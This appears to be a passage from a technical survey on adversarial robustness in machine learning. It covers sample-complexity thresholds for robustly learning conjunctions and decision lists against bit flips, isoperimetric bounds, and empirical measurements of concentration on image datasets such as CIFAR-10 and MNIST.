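*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* shows that, for uniform inputs, monotone conjunctions are robustly learnable from polynomially many examples against O(log n) flips, but not if the number of flips grows faster than log n.

**Above the threshold.** Consider two conjunctions, each over 2r bits, with no bits in common. A random string satisfies each one with probability 2^(−2r), so with at most 2^(2r − 2) examples, there is at least an even chance that every example has label 0 under both, and the learner can't tell them apart. At least half of all strings have r or more ones among the first conjunction's 2r bits. In those strings, the attacker can set the remaining bits to 1 with at most r flips, which makes the first conjunction output 1 while the second almost always still outputs 0. The learner's expected adversarial risk is therefore above 10% when the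 ground truth is at least one of the two conjunctions.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues use this argument to prove a lower bound of 2^(κr) examples for any constant κ < 2 and large enough n (*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, 2022). The bound also applies to every class that contains the monotone conjunctions.

**Below the threshold.** The learner is FIND-S, which shortens its list of bits only when it receives an example labelled 1. If the ground truth has few bits, such examples are common enough for FIND-S to find the exact list. If the ground truth has many, FIND-S may keep extra bits along with the correct ones. It therefore errs only on strings where every bit of the ground truth is 1, and few random strings are close to these.

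For example, let n = 10,000 and r = 5. If the ground truth has at most 21 bits, FIND-S identifies it from 52 million examples with probability at least 95%. If the ground truth has 22 or more bits, at most 0.85% of strings have five or fewer zeros among those bits. In both cases, the adversarial risk is therefore below 1% with probability at least 95%.

The guarantee also covers log-Lipschitz distributions, where the probabilities of adjacent strings differ by at most a constant factor. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) cites the O(log n) result from *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (published in a journal in 2021) among the known guarantees for specific distributions.

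### Why the threshold lies far below √n

The isoperimetric bound guarantees very little expansion at log n flips. For 10,000-bit strings, log₂ n is about 13, and 13 flips expand a ball of measure 1% to only 1.9%. The table below compares the limit on the initial risk with the number of examples that the two-conjunction argument shows is too few.

| Flips, n = 10,000 | Isoperimetry requires an initial risk below | Too few examples for monotone conjunctions |
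|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 256 |
| 13 | 40% | 17 million |
| 20 | 34% | 275 billion |
| 100 | 2.3% | 4 × 10^59 |

The difference comes from the shape of the error region. The isoperimetric limit must hold even when the errors form a ball, but learning a conjunction from too few examples leaves the errors in a subcube. Suppose the ground truth is a conjunction of 40 bits and the learner, having seen only examples labelled 0, always outputs 0. Its errors form a subcube of measure 2^−40, or about 10^−12. The attacker can reach this subcube from 56% of all strings with at most 20 flips. If the errors formed a ball of the same measure, the attacker would need about 350 flips to reach it from half of all strings.

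### Decision lists

A k-decision list is an ordered list of rules, each testing at most k bits, in which the first rule that applies determines the label. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that for every fixed k, these lists are robustly learnable against log n flips under log-Lipschitz distributions. They show that an initial risk below a certain power of 1/n is enough to ensure that log n flips can't raise the risk above a chosen constant.

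The proof needs an upper bound on the expansion of the error region, while Harper's theorem gives a lower bound. The proof divides the region into pieces, each defined by a set of conditions, and each condition involves at most k bits. If a piece has many conditions that share no bits, a random string usually violates too many of them for log n flips to repair. Otherwise, the piece has a few conditions such that every other condition shares a bit with at least one of them. Fixing the bits in those few leaves conditions on at most k − 1 bits each, and the argument repeats.

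The number of examples is polynomial but impractically large. For uniform inputs, the polynomial's degree in 1/ε is of order 8^k · 4^(k²), which is 16,384 for k = 2. Gourdeau and colleagues leave open whether every class learnable from polynomially many examples is also robustly learnable against log n flips under the uniform distribution. They suggest halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold, as the next case.

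### Queries that restore learnability

A learner that can ask for the label of any string can learn a monotone conjunction exactly with n queries. It starts from 11…1, sets one bit at a time to 0, and includes a bit in the conjunction if the label changes. The resulting classifier has no errors for an attacker to reach.

In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) studied learners that can ask for the labels only of strings near their training examples. Under the uniform distribution, these queries do not raise the log n threshold, and the total number of examples and queries still grows exponentially with r. A nearby string has label 1 only if all the listed bits are 1, and the learner doesn't know which bits those are.

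A local equivalence query is more powerful. The learner submits its classifier and a training example, and an oracle reports whether the classifier is correct on every string within a given distance of the example. If it isn't, the oracle returns a string the classifier gets wrong. When this distance equals the attacker's budget, conjunctions become robustly learnable for every distribution and budget.

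For monotone conjunctions, the learner starts with all n bits on its list, as FIND-S does. Each error that the oracle returns is a string with label 1, which removes at least one bit from the list. At most n queries therefore return errors, and each example needs one confirming query. With n = 10,000, a target adversarial risk of 1% and δ = 5%, about 693,000 examples and 703,000 queries are enough. The standard formula gives the same number of examples for an initial risk of 1%.

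If the oracle's distance is even one flip shorter than the attacker's budget, the guarantee fails. Suppose every input is 00…0, and the ground truth is the conjunction of either the first r bits or the first r + 1. Both functions give label 0 to every string within r − 1 flips of 00…0, so the learner can't tell them apart by querying. An attacker with r flips can set the first r bits to 1, and the two functions label the resulting string differently.

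Gourdeau and colleagues compare these queries to adversarial training, in which developers attack a classifier during training and add the errors they find to the training data. To imitate the oracle, developers would need both an attack at least as strong as the one they expect to face and the correct label of every altered string.

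## Does the bound apply to real data?

The bound does not directly apply to real data, because it assumes uniformly random bits, and images, recordings and emails are far from uniformly random. Researchers have proposed ways to extend it and have measured how quickly error regions expand in real image collections. Some error regions there expand very little, yet trained classifiers still fail under small changes.

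### Random strings as images

A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels is a string of 784 bits. If a classifier errs on 1% of all such strings, flipping 33 bits per image, or 4.2% of the pixels, is enough to raise its risk to one half. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and eight bits per value, has 24,576 bits. At the same error rate, the bound is 183 flips, or 0.74% of the bits.

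Both figures treat every possible image as equally likely, and almost every possible image looks like random noise. A random 784-pixel image has 392 white pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14. Suppose a handwritten digit in white on black covers at most 150 pixels. Images with at most 150 white pixels make up less than 10^−69 of all possible images, by the entropy bound on the size of a Hamming ball.

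The 1% error rate is therefore an error rate on static, which a test on digits doesn't measure. If the correct label for static is "not a digit", a classifier that always outputs one of the ten digits has an initial risk of almost 100%. That is already above one half, so the theorem adds nothing. A classifier with an eleventh label for static could misclassify every digit and still have an initial risk below 10^−69.

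### What a flip does to a colour value

Hamming distance counts every bit flip equally, but flipping the highest bit of an 8-bit colour value changes it by 128 steps, while flipping the lowest changes it by one. An attacker who flips the lowest bit of all 3,072 colour values makes a change that hardly anyone would notice, but uses about 17 times the 183 flips allowed. With 183 flips, the attacker could change 183 colour values by half their range, which would leave visible specks.

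A tiny change in value can require more bit flips than a large one. Raising a value from 127 to 128 flips all eight bits, because 01111111 becomes 10000000. A Gray code avoids this by encoding the values so that neighbours differ in only one bit, but in its standard form, flipping the first bit can still turn black into white.

Most research on images instead limits how far each colour value may move. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps. A classifier can resist this attack even on static. Suppose it misclassifies the images whose first colour value is at most 12, which make up 13/256 or 5.1% of all images. The attack adds images whose first value is between 13 and 20, which raises the risk only to 8.2%. Letting the attacker flip a single bit instead would raise it to 26.6%. Robustness therefore depends on how distance is measured as well as on the data.

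### Can the uniform assumption be relaxed?

Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover distributions that generate images, voices or other data of practical interest, and present it as a first step. One reviewer of their paper noted that uniform bits correspond to "fully random images" and asked what the theorem meant for image classification. Another considered uniformity the least realistic assumption and asked whether it could be relaxed.

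The √n rate survives for independent bits with any bias, as McDiarmid's inequality shows. It also tolerates some dependence between bits, provided that no string is much more likely than under the uniform distribution. Suppose that no string has more than M times its uniform probability. An error region that contains a fraction μ of the data then fills at least μ/M of the hypercube. Once its expansion leaves out at most 1/(2M) of all strings, it leaves out at most half of the data. By the two-stage Hoeffding bound, this takes at most

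r = √(n ln(M/μ)/2) + √(n ln(2M)/2)

flips, rounded up. For 784 bits and μ = 1%, data spread evenly over one string in 1,024 gives a bound of 122 flips. If the data fill only one string in 2^100, the bound is 336 flips, not far below the 392 bits in which two random strings differ on average. When the data occupy an exponentially small share of the hypercube, the bound grows in proportion to n and guarantees very little.

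### A generator as a bridge

Diochnos and colleagues mention another way to apply the bound, using the argument that Fawzi and colleagues made for images generated from Gaussian vectors. If the generative model starts from a uniformly random string of bits instead, Harper's theorem applies to that string but not to the image.

Suppose the code has d bits and flipping any one of them changes the image by a distance of at most L. The codes whose images the classifier mislabels form an error region in the hypercube of codes. If that region contains 1% of all codes, about 1.163√d flips are enough to reach it from at least half of all codes, so the corresponding images move by at most about 1.163L√d.

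This is a statement about real data only if the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones. L must also be small, and there is a limit to how small it can be. Two random codes differ in d/2 bits on average, so the average distance D between two generated images is at most Ld/2. L is therefore at least 2D/d, and the guaranteed perturbation cannot be smaller than

2.33D/√d.

For a 100-bit code, this is 23% of the average distance between two unrelated images, and for a 10,000-bit code it is 2.3%. The formula does not include the number of pixels, so if a short code can describe the data, the guarantee is weak even for high-resolution images.

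Fawzi and colleagues estimated the smoothness of generative models for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and used it to derive approximate limits on robustness. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) object in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that such limits apply to generated images, which may differ from real ones.

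### Searching real images for robust error regions

A more direct approach is to search a dataset for an error region that expands slowly. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced the unknown distribution with a sample of images and searched only sets with simple shapes. For limits on the change to each colour value, they covered the densest clusters of images with T boxes and took everything outside the boxes as the error region. They proved that the best region of this kind approaches the true optimum as T grows, if the sample contains at least T⁴ images. However, their search algorithm does not always find the best region.

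On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, they found a region that contained 5.94% of the test images and expanded to 18.13%. For comparison, a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on attacked images had an error rate of 12.70% without an attack and 52.96% under attack, while an error region with 14.22% of the images expanded to only 29.21%. On MNIST, where each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was much smaller. The network's error rate under attack was 10.70%, and a comparable region expanded to 8.28%.

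Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces instead. A simple formula gives the distance from an image to a half-space, so they could calculate each expansion exactly on the sample. They chose the half-spaces' directions from the principal components, the directions in which the images vary most.

They first tested both methods on Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, where the smallest possible expansion is known from theory. If every coordinate can change by up to one standard deviation, the region of measure 5% that expands least grows to 25.95%. The half-space method found a region that grew to 26.37%, and the box method found one that grew to 89.75%. On real images, too, the half-spaces expanded much less than the complements of the boxes.

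| Images | Largest change per value | Box method | Half-space method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |

The CIFAR-10 result means that a classifier with a 5.22% error rate could, in principle, keep its adversarial risk to 6.28%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important reason why existing classifiers are vulnerable on these datasets.

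Apart from sampling error, the figure of about 93.7% is a lower bound on the achievable robustness, because a better search might find a region that expands even less. Such a search can refute the claim that a classifier with a given error rate must fail under attack, but it cannot prove that claim. The classifier is also hypothetical. To construct it, we would have to change the ground-truth labels inside the half-space, and there may be no learning algorithm that can produce such a classifier.

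### Where trained classifiers make their errors

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that these searches ignore the labels. Suppose the inputs form two Gaussian clusters, and a plane between them separates the two labels. The error region that expands least is then a half-space at the far edge of one cluster, where almost any sensible classifier would be right. A trained classifier is more likely to err near the plane.

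To find more realistic error regions, they used CIFAR-10H, which records how several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They defined an image's label uncertainty as

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

If 60% of people choose the official label "cat" and 40% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.8. The average uncertainty was below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that the most robust models misclassified. Zhang and Evans therefore repeated the search using only regions whose average uncertainty was at least 0.17.

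For an error rate of 8% and a limit of 8/255, this restriction lowered the estimated best robustness from about 90% to about 82%. The best model in their 2021 comparison correctly classified 66% of images under attack, so the restriction explains about 8 of the 24 percentage points between that model and the earlier estimate. Zhang and Evans describe 82% as the most one can hope for at this error rate, but their search also covers only some of the possible regions, so the true maximum could be higher.

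They also tested letting a classifier decline to answer on the 2% of images with an uncertainty above 0.7. This raised one model's accuracy under attack from 59.5% to 60.4%. The highest it could have reached was 60.7%, if the model had failed on all of those images. Most of its failures under attack were on images whose labels people found clearer.

### When a robust classifier exists

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) ask what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale the inputs to fit inside the n-dimensional unit ball, measure perturbations by Euclidean distance and use the corrupted-instance definition of a successful attack.

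Suppose a classifier fails on at most a fraction δ of inputs under perturbations of length ε. They prove that, for at least one class, a set of volume at most Ce^(−εn) must contain at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs. C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

The proof uses the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which bounds the volume of an expanded set from below. The inputs that an attacker cannot push out of a region lie at least ε from its border. Removing a layer of thickness ε from any region in the unit ball leaves at most (1 − ε)^n of its volume, which is at most e^(−εn). For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, less than one part in 10^13 of the volume remains.

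Harper's theorem gives a similar condition for bits. If a classifier assigns some label to at most half of all strings, the strings that keep this label under every change of b√n bits make up at most about Φ(−2b) of the hypercube. For 784 pixels and 78 flips, this bound is about 10^−8. Images with at most 150 white pixels make up a far smaller share, so the condition does not rule out a digit classifier that withstands changes to a tenth of the pixels.

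Small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on the distance between classes. Each class needs a set that contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of its inputs, and at most a fraction γ of its inputs may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier can then assign each class's label to all points within ε of that class's set, apart from overlaps. This classifier fails on at most a fraction δ + γ of inputs under attack.

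One of their examples is on the unit sphere, where earlier theorems had seemed to rule out robustness. The first class lies within 0.1 of one pole, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. A classifier that separates the classes with a plane makes no errors without an attack. With a budget of 0.01, an attacker can push 10% of the first class across the plane and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second. If the classes are equally common, the risk under attack is about 5%. The earlier theorems are uninformative here because they depend on the highest density of a class, and the first class has infinite density at the pole.

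The general theorem shows that a classifier exists but not how to train it. Pal and colleagues construct one for data near a few low-dimensional linear subspaces and test it on MNIST.

### Do real images meet these conditions?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the volume condition on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated images. They call data that meet it "localized", since "concentrated" could also refer to concentration of measure. For each class, they fitted a box aligned with the principal components around all the images and wrote its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of colour values.

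| Images | Average λ at 32 × 32 pixels | Average λ at 96 × 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| AI-generated images | 1.28 | 2.70 |

Since λ rises with n, the volume shrinks faster than e^(−λn) would with a fixed λ. The estimates depend on heavy augmentation. The researchers rotated, cropped and filtered the 300 original images in each seed class to produce at least 30,000. Without this step, the boxes would have had zero volume at these resolutions. The boxes enclose only the sampled images, so other images of the same class could lie outside.

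The bound from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* is informative for such data only if πγ is larger than λ, where γ is the mean squared change per colour value. Typical attacks have a γ of 10^−4 or less, so πγ is at most about 0.0003, which is thousands of times smaller than λ.

Although this bound gives no information about the images, attacks on them became easier at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on images from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, with four architectures and several defences. The mean squared change needed to make a network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly fell as the resolution rose. Part of this trend may come from the measure itself, because a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length is averaged over 39 times as many values at the highest resolution as at the lowest, which makes its mean squared change 39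 times smaller.

The experiments do not show whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. The researchers consider this generally intractable to test on real images. The experiments also do not show whether the vulnerability comes from the geometry of the data or from the networks' architecture.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) proposes measuring vulnerability only where data occur. In this theory, the data lie on a low-dimensional surface in the input space. Each point's escape energy is the size of the smallest perturbation that takes it to the classifier's decision boundary. The share of the data whose escape energy is at most δ corresponds to the prediction-change risk. A perturbation may leave the surface, but only points on the surface count towards this share, whereas Harper's theorem counts all 2^n strings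 equally.

Huang also distinguishes between whether a short path to the boundary exists and whether an attack can find it using the information available along the way. Applying the general theory to a particular dataset requires further assumptions about smoothness and statistics.

### Data that consist of bits

Hamming distance is a more natural measure when each bit records a separate fact, such as whether a word occurs in an email. The uniform distribution is still unrealistic, because under it an average email would contain 5,000 of 10,000 listed words. Suppose instead that each word occurs independently in 1% of emails, so that an email contains 100 listed words on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. If a filter misclassifies the 1% of emails with the fewest listed words, an attacker has to delete about 23 words from a typical email to cause an error. That is far fewer than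 the 117 changes in the uniform bound, but it is almost a quarter of the email's listed words.

Real attackers may also be unable to make every flip. Someone who disguises a malicious program can often add features to it, but removing features may stop it from working. Suppose the attacker can only change zeros to ones, and the errors are the strings with at most k ones. Every correctly classified string has more than k ones, so the attacker can't reach an error from it. The risk therefore stays at its initial value for any budget, and no version of the √n bound can hold for all error regions against this attacker.

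De Palma and colleagues tested trained networks on black-or-white MNIST digits, which are real binary data. On average, about 10 bit flips were enough to change a network's answer on a correctly classified test image. For uniformly random strings of the same length, the bound for balanced classifiers is about 12 flips. That bound does not apply to the test images, so Harper's theorem does not explain why so few flips were enough.
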